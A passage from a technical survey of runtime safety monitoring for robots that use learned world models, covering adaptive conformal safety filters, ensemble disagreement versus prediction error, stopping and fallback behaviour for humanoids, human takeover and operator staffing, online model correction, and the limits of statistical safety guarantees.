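Suppose the world model predicts that the mug will pass the vase with a safety value of 0.4, and the threshold is 0.15. While recent errors are small, the search covers only states close to the prediction. The lowest value it finds might be 0.3, so the filter accepts the action. If the mug then starts to slip, the errors grow, and the search radius grows with them. The search may now find a state with a value of 0.05, so the filter switches to the fallback even though the world model's prediction still looks safe.

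The radius has an upper limit because latent states far from the prediction may not correspond to any possible scene. The filter starts at this limit, since it has no errors to learn from yet.

### How adaptive conformal inference sets the radius

A fixed conformal threshold fails when conditions change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the threshold after every observation. In Cao and Bansal's filter, a miss is a step where the prediction error exceeds the radius, and every other step is a hit. The developer chooses a target share of misses, α, and a step size, λ. The filter keeps a working level α(*t*), sets the radius so that it covers a share 1 − α(*t*) of past errors, and then updates the level:

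α(*t* + 1) = α(*t*) + λ(α − err(*t*)),

where err(*t*) is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit.

Cao and Bansal use a target miss rate of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05. The level starts at 0.2, so the radius covers 80% of past errors. After a miss, the level falls to 0.2 + 0.05 × (0.2 − 1) = 0.16, and the radius grows to cover 84%. After a hit, it rises to 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.21, and the radius shrinks to cover 79%. One miss lowers the level as much as four hits raise it, so the level holds steady when one step in five is a miss.

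At 15 decisions a second, five misses in a row bring the level from 0.2 to zero in a third of a second. The formula then gives an infinite radius, so the upper limit applies. A smaller step size makes the radius steadier but slower to respond. With the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used for their tests on stock prices, the same change would take 50 misses.

Gibbs and Candès prove a limit on the share of misses that requires no assumptions about the data, not even exchangeability. When the level falls to zero or below, the radius is infinite and the next step cannot be a miss. When the level rises above 1, the next step must be one. The level therefore always stays between −λ and 1 + λ. Because each hit or miss moves the level by a known amount, the share of misses cannot stray far from the target. Over *T* steps, the difference is at most

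(max{α, 1 − α} + λ) / (*T*λ) = (0.8 + 0.05) / (0.05 × *T*) = 17/*T*.

| Steps | Time at 15 decisions a second | 17/*T* | Share of misses the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.1 seconds | 1 | Any |
| 85 | 5.7 seconds | 0.2 | 0% to 40% |
| 340 | 23 seconds | 0.05 | 15% to 25% |
| 1,700 | 1.9 minutes | 0.01 | 19% to 21% |

The bound gives almost no information about a movement that lasts a few seconds. The actual limit on excess misses is tighter than the formula's, because the level starts at 0.2 and cannot fall below −0.05. Misses can therefore exceed 20% of the steps by at most 0.25/0.05, or five. In 85 steps, that allows 22 misses, or 26%.

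Even so, the limit applies only to the average, so *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as a weaker guarantee than the usual one. In a run of 340 steps, the filter may have 73 misses and still meet the limit. If the gripper touches the mug in only ten of those steps, the radius could be too small in several of the ten.

The upper limit on the radius weakens the guarantee further. Cao and Bansal prove a separate bound for the limited radius, but it requires the new run to be exchangeable with the calibration runs. With the settings from their hardware tests, there is at least a 75% chance that the fraction of steps that are misses is no more than 0.45 + 17/*T*. They acknowledge that the filter's own interventions can break exchangeability if the calibration runs contain no recovery movements. These figures are not collision probabilities, because a miss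 can be harmless and an accident can still follow a hit.

### A slippery car, a vase and a tomato

Cao and Bansal first tested the filter on a simulated car that had to avoid obstacles. They trained the world model on 1,500 runs on a normal surface, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. In the example run, the prediction error jumped as soon as the car entered the zone. The radius grew, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle.

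The UNISafe filter, which treats high ensemble disagreement as danger, did not prevent the car from crashing. The networks had all learned the same normal speed, so they made the same wrong prediction, and disagreement stayed below the filter's threshold until the collision. A map of the disagreement values showed no visible difference between the slippery zone and the rest of the track. Another filter, ACoFi, checks whether the safety values are consistent from one step to the next. The values were consistent, but with the wrong world model, and that car also crashed.

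In the second test, a simulated arm had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. Cao and Bansal trained the world model on 3,000 runs, 1,286 of which failed. They then tested the filters under normal conditions and with two kinds of mismatch. In one, each prediction covered a longer or shorter time than the real control step. In the other, the camera images arrived two or four steps late.

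Under normal conditions, the filter based on prediction error had the fewest failures and completed about as many runs as the others. With the mismatches, it completed the most runs and had far fewer failures than ACoFi or LatentSafe, which does not adjust for model error. UNISafe had even fewer failures, but it often stalled because it repeatedly classified the scene as unfamiliar and switched to the fallback, which left the arm in states it also classified as unfamiliar. The prediction-error filter also caused more unfinished runs than it had under normal conditions, partly because the policy had not learned to resume its task after an intervention. Stalling is much less harmful than breaking a vase, but operators may not tolerate a robot that keeps doing it.

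In the hardware test, a robot arm tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a trash can. Under each of three conditions, Cao and Bansal tested each of four filters by replaying 20 recordings that had ended in failure and 20 that had ended in success, for a total of 480 runs. In normal conditions, every filter prevented many failures. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented few, while UNISafe and the new filter still prevented many. When the images arrived ten steps (about two-thirds of a second) late, the best of the other filters prevented only half as many failures as the new one.

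The new filter took 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 to 18 for the others. This is fast enough for 15 decisions a second, but it ran on a workstation with a powerful graphics card. The results are also rough because each condition had only 20 recordings of each kind. Because the arm replayed recorded actions, the test did not show how a policy would respond after an intervention or whether UNISafe would stall on the real arm.

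### Changed physics in a familiar-looking scene

Hansen and Wang found that internal signals predict hallucination well, while ensemble disagreement completely missed the slippery zone. Khan and Šiljak's *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) helps explain how both can be true. They trained three predictors using a fixed image encoder for PushT, a simulated task where a disc pushes a T-shaped block. They then ran 200 pairs of simulations, with each pair identical until something changed partway through one run. The table gives the ratio between the changed run and the unchanged one.

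| Change | Error in the block's predicted position | Prediction error in latent space | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The floor becomes slippery | × 2.79 | × 2.08 | × 0.77 |
| The disc starts to grip the block | × 1.45 | × 1.30 | × 1.07 |
| Something shoves the block | × 11.2 | × 5.08 | × 1.00 |

When the floor became slippery, the predictions got much worse but disagreement fell. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. Disagreement rose most, by 13%, when the lighting changed, which did not affect how anything moved. Prediction error was also imperfect, since it did not respond when the arm became sluggish, though the predicted positions did not get worse in that case.

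The predictors missed the slippery floor because they made little use of the block's motion. Each one received the last three images. When Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier images with copies of the current one, which removes all sign of motion, the error on the slippery floor changed by less than 3%. A separate classifier could often recognize the slippery floor from the same encoded images (AUROC 0.77), so they did contain the evidence. But the predictors had not learned to rely on it, because friction never varied in the training data and the current image and action were nearly enough to predict the next image. Adding more predictors trained in the same way would not help, since they would all fail to use the same evidence.

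Statisticians distinguish covariate shift, a change in the inputs, from concept shift, a change in what follows from the same inputs. New lighting is a covariate shift, while a slippery floor is mostly a concept shift because the same image and action now lead to a different result. Ensemble disagreement measures how familiar the inputs are, so it can detect covariate shift but may miss concept shift.

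A slippery floor is still a gap in data coverage in the broad sense, because the training data contained no slippery floors. Hansen and Wang can therefore be right about the cause of hallucination even if internal signals don't reveal every case. They tested new tasks and rare situations, which look different on camera. Khan and Šiljak did not test Hansen and Wang's three signals, but those signals also come entirely from the model's own predictions, so they could miss a change that doesn't affect those predictions. UNISafe's response to the sudden jerk in the tomato experiment fits the same distinction, because a jerk is an unusual action and therefore an unusual input.

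Khan and Šiljak's evidence is limited because it comes from one simulated task, and they trained their three predictors for only about 5% as long as the published version of the model. However, the published version also ignored the block's motion. Disagreement between the predictors kept rising over 50 steps, so the drift that Berger and colleagues found did not appear. But disagreement became less useful further ahead, as its rank correlation with the error fell from 0.56 at one step to 0.22 at 15 steps.

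In the warehouse robot, an internal signal might detect an unfamiliar kind of pallet before the robot approaches it, but a transparent film of oil on the floor may become apparent only when the robot brakes and travels farther than predicted.

### Results of actions the robot did not take

Prediction error measures the model's accuracy only for the action the robot carried out, but a filter or planner has to compare several possible actions. For example, a robot arm might be able to push a mug gently, moderately or hard towards a vase 13 centimetres away.

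| Push | Real movement | Model A predicts | Model B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 10 cm | 13 cm | 12 cm |
| Moderate | 12 cm | 15 cm | 12 cm |
| Hard | 14 cm | 17 cm | 12 cm |

For a moderate push, model B's prediction is exact and model A's is off by 3 centimetres. But model B predicts the same result for every push, so relying on it would allow the hard push, which hits the vase. Model A's predictions are too cautious, but they correctly reflect how the results differ between pushes.

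Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, measured this problem by returning a simulator to the same state and trying 300 action sequences from it. They split the squared prediction error into a part shared by all the sequences, like model A's 3 centimetres, and a part that differs between them, like model B's. The shared part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, however, correcting only the differing part ranked the actions better than correcting only the shared part, even though it left a larger total error. In a separate test of another model, correcting the shared part worked better on two tasks, so neither part always matters more. The size of the error alone therefore doesn't show how much it will harm decisions.

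When a filter blocks an action, its outcome is never observed, so the supervisor cannot directly count its false alarms. The safety value also depends on what the fallback would do next, and prediction error can test predictions about the fallback only when it takes over.

### Predictions that have not yet come due

A supervisor must wait two seconds to measure the error of a two-second prediction, and by then a warehouse robot moving at 2 m/s has travelled 4 metres. Cao and Bansal's filter therefore measures the error of one-step predictions, although its safety value depends on what the world model learned about events many steps ahead.

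A model with small one-step errors can still make inaccurate long predictions, because errors can compound. The supervisor could save longer predictions and later compare them with what happened. This would show how accurate they had been over the last few seconds, which is useful if conditions stay the same. It would not help with the first contact between the mug and the shelf, because the robot's earlier movements through empty space provide little information about contact.

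Cao and Bansal call their method reactive for a similar reason. It becomes more cautious only after some error appears. This works if the first error is small and the robot still has time to respond, as with the car that entered the slippery zone some distance from the obstacle. It may fail if the first large error is the accident itself, such as a glass cracking when the gripper closes.

### Facts the encoder leaves out

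Latent prediction error is the difference between the latent state the world model predicted and the one the encoder computes from the new image. If the encoder omits a clear glass vase, the vase is missing from both states, so the error can stay near zero as the robot's arm moves towards the vase.

Low prediction error can even be a symptom of this problem. In an extreme case, Min and colleagues removed the part of the training that keeps one model's latent states distinct. The model's prediction error fell by a factor of about 10,000, but its success rate fell on every task because the latent states had become too similar to be useful.

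A general error measure can hide a world model's mistake about an important fact, even when the latent state contains that fact. Vakalis tested three versions of a world model on a simulated running figure. The figure's speed could be read from the latent state, and the overall predicted change in that state after an action pointed in nearly the right direction. But the part of the change that represented speed was almost unrelated to the real effect and about twice as large as it should have been. The model's predictions of how actions affect speed were worse than assuming that actions had no effect.

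Vakalis therefore recommends three checks in order. Developers first check whether they can read the fact from latent states computed from real images, then whether the real effect of an action shows up in those states, and finally whether the model predicts that effect. For the arm, the fact could be the distance between the mug and the vase. During operation, a supervisor could measure this distance with a depth camera and compare it with the model's prediction. This would detect errors that the encoder hides, but only for quantities that someone has thought to measure.

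### Model error and chance

A large prediction error does not always mean the world model is wrong. If a mug is equally likely to tip either way when the gripper lets go, a good model gives each outcome a probability of one half, but any single prediction will still be wrong half the time. In one of the tomato runs, the prediction error spiked when the arm picked up the dustpan and the tomato bounced unpredictably, although this was not the failure the filter had to prevent.

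A model that predicts probabilities allows a fairer test, but one event is seldom enough to judge it, so a robot may fail several times before the model's error is clear. Suppose the model gives each grasp of a mug a 10% chance of slipping. One slip is unremarkable. If the robot drops the mug in six of ten grasps, the model is almost certainly wrong. Were the 10% estimate right, six or more drops would happen in only about one in 7,000 sets of ten grasps.

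Whether an event appears random also depends on what the model can observe. Khan and Šiljak point out that an unseen shove appears as random noise to a world model, even though a camera facing the other way might have shown it coming. Adding another sensor might make the shove predictable, but more training on the same images would not.

Faulty or late sensor readings also produce prediction errors. In the tests with delayed images, the error rose because the images were out of date; the world model's representation of how tomatoes move had not changed. Slowing down is sensible whether the error comes from the sensors or the world model, but retraining the world model would not fix a camera delay.

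## Responding to an alarm: stopping, human takeover and correcting the model

Slowing down interrupts a robot's work least. If that is not enough, the supervisor can move the robot back to a position it can recover from, ask a person for help, or stop the robot altogether. Amazon's proposed supervisor grades its responses similarly. Correcting the world model comes later and does not address the present danger, but without it the same alarm may keep returning.

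### From slowing down to stopping

An arm that moves at 10 centimetres a second and takes an image every tenth of a second travels 1 centimetre between images. Slowing it to a quarter of that speed cuts the distance to 2.5 millimetres, so the supervisor can check four times as many predictions before the mug reaches the vase. The robot keeps working, so a false alarm delays the task by only a few seconds. But slowing down does not correct a bad plan, so if the path runs through a clear glass vase, the arm will still hit it, though with less force.

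Retracting usually means moving back along the path the arm has just taken. That path was clear a moment ago, so the supervisor doesn't have to rely on a world model's prediction, which may be wrong. Retracting can still be unsafe if the gripper is holding a drawer handle or somebody has stepped behind the arm. It also doesn't fix whatever caused the alarm. If the scene hasn't changed, the policy may output the same action again, and the arm will go back and forth. The supervisor should therefore count the attempts and call a person after two or three.

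A person may take a minute to answer an alarm, which is far too long to save a tipping vase, so the fallback has to act first and leave the robot in a position it can hold while it waits. A full stop interrupts the work most, because somebody usually has to find the cause and restart the robot.

### Why cutting power can make a robot fall

When a wheeled robot cuts power to its motors, it brakes or coasts to a standstill and stays there without energy or computation. A walking two-legged robot falls over if its motors lose power. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this difference the fail-passive gap. A humanoid can stand still only while it has power and its balancing software works, so its safe state depends on software that may be at fault.

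Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a work cell around a Unitree G1, a humanoid that moved small cubes in an area of 3 by 1.5 metres. If someone crosses a light beam on the open side or presses the emergency stop, a controller outside the robot sends a wireless command, and the robot halts in a balanced standing position. It also halts if it loses the connection. The researchers cut the connection in four different ways, three times each, and the robot came to a stable stand in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. Twelve successes are too few to rule out a failure rate of about 20%.

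An abrupt stop can be more dangerous than a gradual one because it may make a humanoid robot lose its balance. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to put that foot down before it can stop. Ding and colleagues estimate a worst case of about 1.1 seconds from detection to standstill. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers nearly 1.8 metres in that time, and the robot may be walking towards them.

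Designers can also try to predict whether a stop will succeed. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) recorded a G1 as it fetched objects from a conveyor. They copied moments from these runs into a simulator, triggered the fallback at each one, and noted whether the robot reached a stable stance without falling or hitting anything. They then trained a neural network to predict the result from the robot's current state. A supervisor could use these predictions to stop the robot while stopping is still safe, as Simplex does with its recoverable set.

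In simulation, the fallback failed from about 30% of the sampled states, mostly while the robot was picking up or putting down an object. The robot rarely fell. More often, its legs stayed still while its upper body hit something. The fallback moves the arms to a fixed posture regardless of what is nearby, so whether it is safe depends on the robot's surroundings.

Setting the network to miss fewer dangers also makes it raise more false alarms. At the strictest threshold in one simulated test, it recognized 99% of the unsafe states but only 62% of the safe ones. On five new runs of the real robot, it recognized 94% of the unsafe states and 70% of the safe ones, so an automatic stop based on it would often interrupt the work needlessly. On a floor with more friction than in training, it recognized 75% of the unsafe states instead of 89%. The robot's feet no longer slid slightly as it braked,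 so it tipped when it stopped suddenly.

Some falls will happen anyway. *SafeFall* (2025) describes a detector that switches control, once a fall is unavoidable, to a policy trained to spread the impact and protect fragile parts. This can save an expensive robot, but it does not protect a person standing where the robot lands.

Stopping can be the wrong response even for a wheeled robot that stays stable when it stops. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) examines incidents with driverless cars, many of which required emergency crews to contact remote staff or switch off the self-driving system by hand. A warehouse robot that stops in front of a fire exit causes a similar problem, so its fallback may need to include moving out of the way.

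### Why the policy may be unable to resume

Demonstrations usually start with the arm in a normal position, not partway through a task, so a fallback can leave the robot in a situation that is rare in its policy's training data. *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* reports real-robot tests in which a policy starting from familiar positions put a peach in a box in 90% of trials and opened a drawer in 70%. From unusual arm positions, the rates fell to 40% and 20%. Each rate comes from only 20 trials. The researchers also chose abnormal positions on purpose, so an ordinary retraction might lower the success rate less.

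The state of the task may also be unclear. After an interrupted grasp, a cube could be in the robot's hand, on the conveyor or on the floor. Before returning control to the policy, the supervisor can check what the gripper holds and move the arm to a normal starting position. Developers can also record demonstrations that begin where the fallback ends. In the Siemens cell, the robot stays still until a person has cleared the cause and confirmed the restart.

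### When to ask for help

A simple rule can determine when a robot calls a person. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) uses one for tunnel-exploring robots that sends an alert if the robot has moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds, or if its map has not grown for 10 seconds. The rule does not account for whether a person could help. For example, an operator can guide a robot around debris by marking a point on the map, but cannot free a jammed wheel that way.

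Jiang and colleagues therefore trained a policy to decide when to ask for human help, using data from 134 simulated missions. It learns to estimate how much progress the robot would make alone and with human help. A request earns 6 to 11 points if a person responds and the robot then makes progress. It loses a point if the help achieves nothing, or if nobody responds and the robot manages on its own.

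In simulation and in a user study with a real robot, this policy explored more per alert than the fixed rule and reduced the operators' workload. It is rewarded only for progress, which suits a tunnel where a bad decision mostly wastes time. A robot working near people also needs to ask an operator for help when the expected gain in progress is small but the possible harm is large.

### How many robots one person can cover

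People can respond to an alarm remotely. *AIRoA MoMa* (2026) describes remote centres whose operators steer robots at several sites. An operator can steer the robot directly or only give guidance, such as a new route, and leave the driving to the robot. Direct steering is more sensitive to delay, because the operator reacts to an outdated picture. Guidance avoids much of this problem, but *When Stopping Fails* notes that the vehicle must be able to interpret the guidance unambiguously.

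The number of operators needed depends on how often robots raise alarms and how long each alarm takes to handle. Suppose 20 robots each raise three alarms an hour and each alarm takes two minutes. That makes 60 alarms and 120 minutes of work per hour, enough to occupy two people completely.

Two people would not be enough in practice, because alarms arrive at random and some come at the same time. The table uses the standard queueing formula for random arrivals, with handling times that vary around two minutes.

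| Operators | Share of time busy | Alarms that have to wait | Average wait over all alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | Nearly all | Grows until waiting robots raise fewer alarms |
| 3 | 67% | 44% | 53 seconds |
| 4 | 50% | 17% | 10 seconds |

The formula treats alarms as independent. If a lighting change sets off alarms on all 20 robots at once, even four operators will have a long queue.

False alarms make up much of this load when failures are rare. If three in four alarms are false and an operator can dismiss each false one in 30 seconds, the total falls from 120 to 52.5 minutes an hour. Showing the operator clearly what set off the alarm could therefore save as much work as making the monitor more accurate.

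In *HELP*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two people supervise twelve real robots. One stayed at a remote-control station and took over robots in difficulty, while the other walked among the robots, called for takeovers and put objects back in place. This division of work saved the trained remote operator from constantly switching between jobs. When a takeover began, the software deleted the policy's remaining planned actions so that the robot would not carry them out under human control.

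The ratio of six robots per person would not hold for every fleet. If each robot raised three alarms an hour and each alarm took two minutes of remote control, twelve robots would need 72 minutes of control per hour, more than one operator can give. The robots were also practising, so a failed attempt required little more than a reset. Staff in a hospital or shop could not let robots fail so freely.

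### Takeovers as training data

Every takeover provides an example of a situation the policy could not handle and of how a person resolved it. Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023) introduced an early system that used both, the Sirius runtime monitor, in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*. It treats the moments just before a person intervenes as failures, so developers can collect examples of failure without letting the robot break anything. During operation, a world model samples 200 possible futures, each ten steps long. The monitor calls a person if those futures look too unfamiliar or if it has repeatedly predicted failure over the last few steps.

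On two simulated and two real tasks, success rates with human help were on average 32% higher, in relative terms, than with earlier methods. In the last round of packing coffee pods, for example, the rate was 92.5% rather than 57.5%. The system also made 16% better use of human effort, measured as the success rate divided by 1 + *H*/*T*, where *H*/*T* is the amount of human intervention relative to the length of the runs. The penalty for heavy human involvement is lenient, since a person who did everything and always succeeded would score 0.5, the same as a robot that worked alone and failed half the time. Each task involved only one person, who had to watch the entire first round.

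*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to many tasks with a system called Sirius-Fleet. The researchers trained one world model, left it unchanged, and updated the policy and the alarms after each round of work. The combined success rate of robots and people averaged more than 95%. The alarm threshold for unfamiliar scenes loosened on tasks where people intervened less. This reduces people's workload as the policy improves, but it assumes that they notice the mistakes. If a tired operator lets errors pass, the intervention rate falls and the threshold loosens even though the policy has not improved.

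Later systems select their training data more carefully. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which covers 96 robots, trains the policy on one-second chunks of successful runs, using chunks in which a person chose every action. It also skips the first few possible chunks of each takeover, when the person may still be getting used to the situation. HELP also keeps useful parts of the robots' own runs. A separate model removes idle time and the actions that led to failures, but keeps progress and recoveries. Policies trained on this data succeeded 80% to 95% of the time on four real tasks and completed tasks 1.7 to 4.2 times as fast as the starting model.

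### Adjusting predictions with recent errors

Human corrections improve the policy, but the world model may still mispredict what its actions do. The feedback world model corrects predictions during a run without changing any of the model's parameters. It keeps a running estimate, *z̄*, of where the corrected predictions so far would have put the robot and its surroundings. At each step it computes the gap between the observed latent state and this estimate, *e*(*t*) = *z*(*t*) − *z̄*(*t*), and adds a fraction *g* of the gap to the next prediction:

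corrected prediction = *ẑ*(*t* + 1) + *g* · *e*(*t*)

Suppose the world model predicts that each push will move a mug 10 millimetres, but a sticky shelf limits every push to 8. With *g* = 0.5, the prediction error halves at every step.

| Push | Model's prediction | Correction | Corrected prediction | Real movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 mm | 0 | 10 mm | 8 mm |
| 2 | 10 mm | −1 mm | 9 mm | 8 mm |
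| 3 | 10 mm | −1.5 mm | 8.5 mm | 8 mm |
| 4 | 10 mm | −1.75 mm | 8.25 mm | 8 mm |

When a real robot arm started in unusual positions, the correction cut the average squared prediction error by 76.4% for opening a drawer and 65.4% for moving a peach, which are among the best cases. In simulated tasks with five kinds of altered conditions, the reductions ranged from 6.8% with noisy sensors to 47.8% with changed lighting.

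The policy also did better when the researchers used the corrected predictions to guide its actions. From the unusual positions, its success rate rose from 40% to 80% with the peach and from 20% to 70% with the drawer. Both the guidance and the correction contributed to these gains. On seven simulated tasks, the policy's average success rate was 40% alone, 43% with guidance from the uncorrected model and 52% with the complete method.

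The correction works best when the error stays roughly constant. If the mug leaves the sticky patch, the next corrected prediction will be about 2 millimetres too short. The method also adds the same correction to the prediction for every action the robot is considering. It can remove an error that all those predictions share, but it cannot fix a model that predicts the same movement for a gentle push and a hard one.

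### Estimating and cancelling a fault

Sometimes the world model is accurate but the robot does not move as the software commands. A slipped joint might turn every movement 10 degrees to the left, so that a 10-centimetre reach ends 1.7 centimetres off target. *ACTUS How Uncertain Is My Action?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, ACTUS, that finds such faults using the unchanged world model. It calculates what the camera would have shown if the movement had been off by various angles or amounts, and looks for the fault that best explains the real images. Once the evidence is strong enough to raise an alarm, the software adjusts its commands to cancel the fault, for example by aiming 10 degrees to the right to correct a 10-degree turn to the left.

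Li and colleagues tested this on a small real arm by shifting its base joint by 10 degrees in a way the joint sensors did not register. ACTUS estimated the shift at 10.1 degrees using the wrist camera. Correcting for the shift reduced the median error in reaching a target from 36–38 millimetres to 3.0–5.5 millimetres, which is about how much the arm's position varies when it repeats the same movement without a fault.

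In a simulated block-pushing task, faults cut the success rate from 87% to 65%, and ACTUS brought it back to 86%. Of five methods that instead changed the world model's parameters or added small trained modules, one raised the success rate by 2.3 percentage points and four lowered it. Li and colleagues suggest that these methods absorbed the fault into the model. ACTUS had one advantage in the comparison, because its developers specified in advance what kinds of fault it should detect.

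ACTUS can correct only faults that turn, stretch or skew the commanded movements, so it cannot correct for a slippery floor or a heavy mug. It also cannot make a weak motor exceed its limits. In the main simulated tests, it pooled data from 50 runs with the same fault. A single robot doing one run at a time needed up to 16 runs to recover 86% of the possible gain. On a harder task, correcting from the start instead of waiting for an alarm reduced performance by 7.5 percentage points when there was no fault, because the method found one anyway. A slipped joint may keep slipping, so the software should report the fault to a technician even if it can correct for it.

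### Retraining while the robot works

If neither method covers a change in conditions, developers can retrain the world model. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) automated this with DreamerV3. The software compares each prediction of the next 15 steps with what happens. If the error in the predicted observations or rewards moves more than three standard deviations from its recent average, the robot starts to retrain both its world model and its policy on new experience.

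After its hind-leg motors lost two-thirds of their speed, a simulated four-legged robot took about four minutes on average to walk steadily again. In one other run it never recovered, and the software ended the attempt. After training in simulation, a real one-tenth-scale car took about eight minutes to drive stably and over half an hour to match its simulated performance, and it crashed into walls in the meantime.

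The researchers then put socks on the car's rear wheels. It began to spin in corners and its reward fell by about 20%, but the average error in its predicted observations barely changed. The error in the car's predicted turning rate had jumped, but averaging it with the other errors hid the increase. The car learned to drive a little more slowly.

Domberg and Schildbach acknowledge that a robot learning this way must make a mistake several times before it learns to avoid it. That is acceptable for a model car, but not for a warehouse robot working among people, which should fall back to a safe state while developers retrain its model elsewhere.

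Correcting the model also requires deciding which new data to collect. The model's own uncertainty is a poor guide, because it tends to be unreliable in the same situations as the model's predictions. *World Action Verifier* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a separate network trained on videos to propose plausible next scenes. A second network infers an action that could lead to each scene, and the world model predicts the result of that action. The robot then tries the action whose predicted result differs most from the proposed scene. On nine simulated tasks, this halved the data needed. But the method deliberately selects actions with uncertain results, so a real robot should try them only in a closed test area.

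### What an update invalidates

A retrained world model represents the same scene with different numbers. Suppose an alarm goes off when the distance between the predicted and observed latent states exceeds 0.4. If retraining halves all distances in the latent space, the same threshold will permit physical errors twice as large. Retraining also affects every part that reads the latent states, including the failure classifier and the network that estimates safety values. Leaving the encoder unchanged avoids some of these problems, but the new model's prediction errors will still be distributed differently, so the developer needs new calibration runs.

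Earlier safety tests also lose much of their value when the model changes. Repeating 300 two-minute runs takes ten hours on one robot, which is too long for a developer who updates the model every night, but a fleet can share the work. The new model can also run alongside the old one for a few days without controlling anything, while the software compares both sets of predictions with what happens. This tests the predictions, but not how the robot would behave if it acted on them.

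Retraining can also hide a fault. If a warehouse robot's brakes are wearing out, a retrained model will correctly predict longer stopping distances, and the safety filter will brake earlier. But the prediction error will return to its usual level, so the alarm that should have alerted a technician will stop while the brakes continue to wear. The trigger that Domberg and Schildbach use could miss slow wear because the recent average rises with it.

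Their method also discards all data from before the change so that outdated data does not slow learning. The model may then become less accurate in normal conditions and might need retraining once the socks come off.

One safeguard is to keep a copy of the original world model that is never retrained. The copy's prediction error will keep growing as the brakes wear, whatever the updated model has learned. Another safeguard is a fixed limit on something measurable, such as a minimum braking rate of 1.5 m/s², below which the robot goes out of service.

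## What statistical guarantees, standards and law can establish

Establishing that a robot with a learned policy and world model is safe enough to work near people is much harder than measuring whether its brakes still slow it at 1.5 m/s². Developers can count test runs, calibrate thresholds or prove theorems, but all three kinds of evidence depend on conditions that may change once the robot is at work.

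### What a series of clean runs proves

If a robot fails with probability *p* in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A developer who sees no failures in *n* runs can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For the arm's 300 runs without touching the vase, that limit is about 1%.

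| Runs without a failure | Failure rate they rule out | Time for one robot at two minutes a run |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Above 1% | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% | 4 days |
| 30,000 | Above 0.01% | 6 weeks |
| 3,000,000 | Above 1 in a million | 11 years |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the developer would then need about 470 runs to support the same 1%.

A fleet can complete the runs faster, but the runs may not be independent. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 30 arrangements of the shelf, each repeated ten times. If the arm always does the same thing in the same arrangement, the repeats add no information. The developer then has 30 independent results, which support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 10%.

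*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without the test driver intervening, and concludes that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. The evidence for that rate is weak, because a car that averaged one failure per million miles would still have a 37% chance of such a clean record. At 95% confidence, the record supports only a rate below three per million miles. The paper adds that the estimate could stop holding if other drivers became more aggressive around self-driving cars as they got used to them. Warehouse workers might similarly start to cut in front of robots that always brake.

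### Why conformal guarantees are averages

Conformal calibration limits the average error rate across all the cases the robot might meet, so the rate can be much higher in a dangerous group of cases. Suppose one unsafe action in ten starts with the gripper already close to the vase. A filter that accepts 20% of those actions and none of the other unsafe ones has an average miss rate of 2%, which may meet its target.

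The limit also applies to each unsafe action, not to a whole day's work. If the policy proposes 20 unsafe actions in a day and the filter has a 2% chance of accepting each one, independently of the others, the chance that it accepts at least one is 33%.

Guaranteeing a lower miss rate takes more unsafe examples. The theorem that Mootz and colleagues used to calibrate their filters in a simulated maze requires at least 1/δ − 1 unsafe examples for a miss rate of δ, which is 49 examples for 2% and 999 for 0.1%. These are easy to generate in a simulator, but on a real robot somebody has to observe or stage 999 actions that end badly. The developers must also finish training the encoder and the filter before they look at the calibration examples.

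A supervisor can break the exchangeability that its own calibration assumes, because it changes what the robot does. Suppose the developers recorded their calibration runs without the filter. Once the filter is on, it often stops the arm near the vase, and the policy tries again from there. The share of unsafe proposals that start near the vase therefore rises from a tenth to half. At the same threshold, the filter still accepts 20% of these proposals and none of the other unsafe ones, so its miss rate rises from 2% to 10%.

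The developers can record new calibration runs with the supervisor switched on, but if they change the threshold as a result, the robot's behaviour changes again. A cleaner test is to fix every setting, run the complete system and count its failures. The 3/*n* rule then applies again, so showing a low failure rate takes many runs. Adaptive conformal inference does not need exchangeability, but it limits only the long-run average error rate.

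### What a proof in latent space assumes

A mathematical proof can cover every case rather than an average, provided its assumptions hold. *LUCID*, the method in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026), searches for the worst outcome within a set of plausible deviations from the world model's prediction. Its safety values are provably never too optimistic if real behaviour always stays within that set. But conformal calibration, which determines the size of the set, can guarantee coverage only on average. The proof also assumes that the latent state contains everything needed to predict what happens next.

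Two other results show how much room a filter must leave when such assumptions fail. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, applied control barrier functions to latent states. Lutkus and colleagues proved that a barrier that works in the world model also protects the real robot if the filter keeps an extra margin of

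*L*γ/α,

where γ is the largest error in the predicted rate of change of the latent state, *L* is the most the barrier can change per unit of latent state, and α sets how quickly the filter lets the margin shrink.

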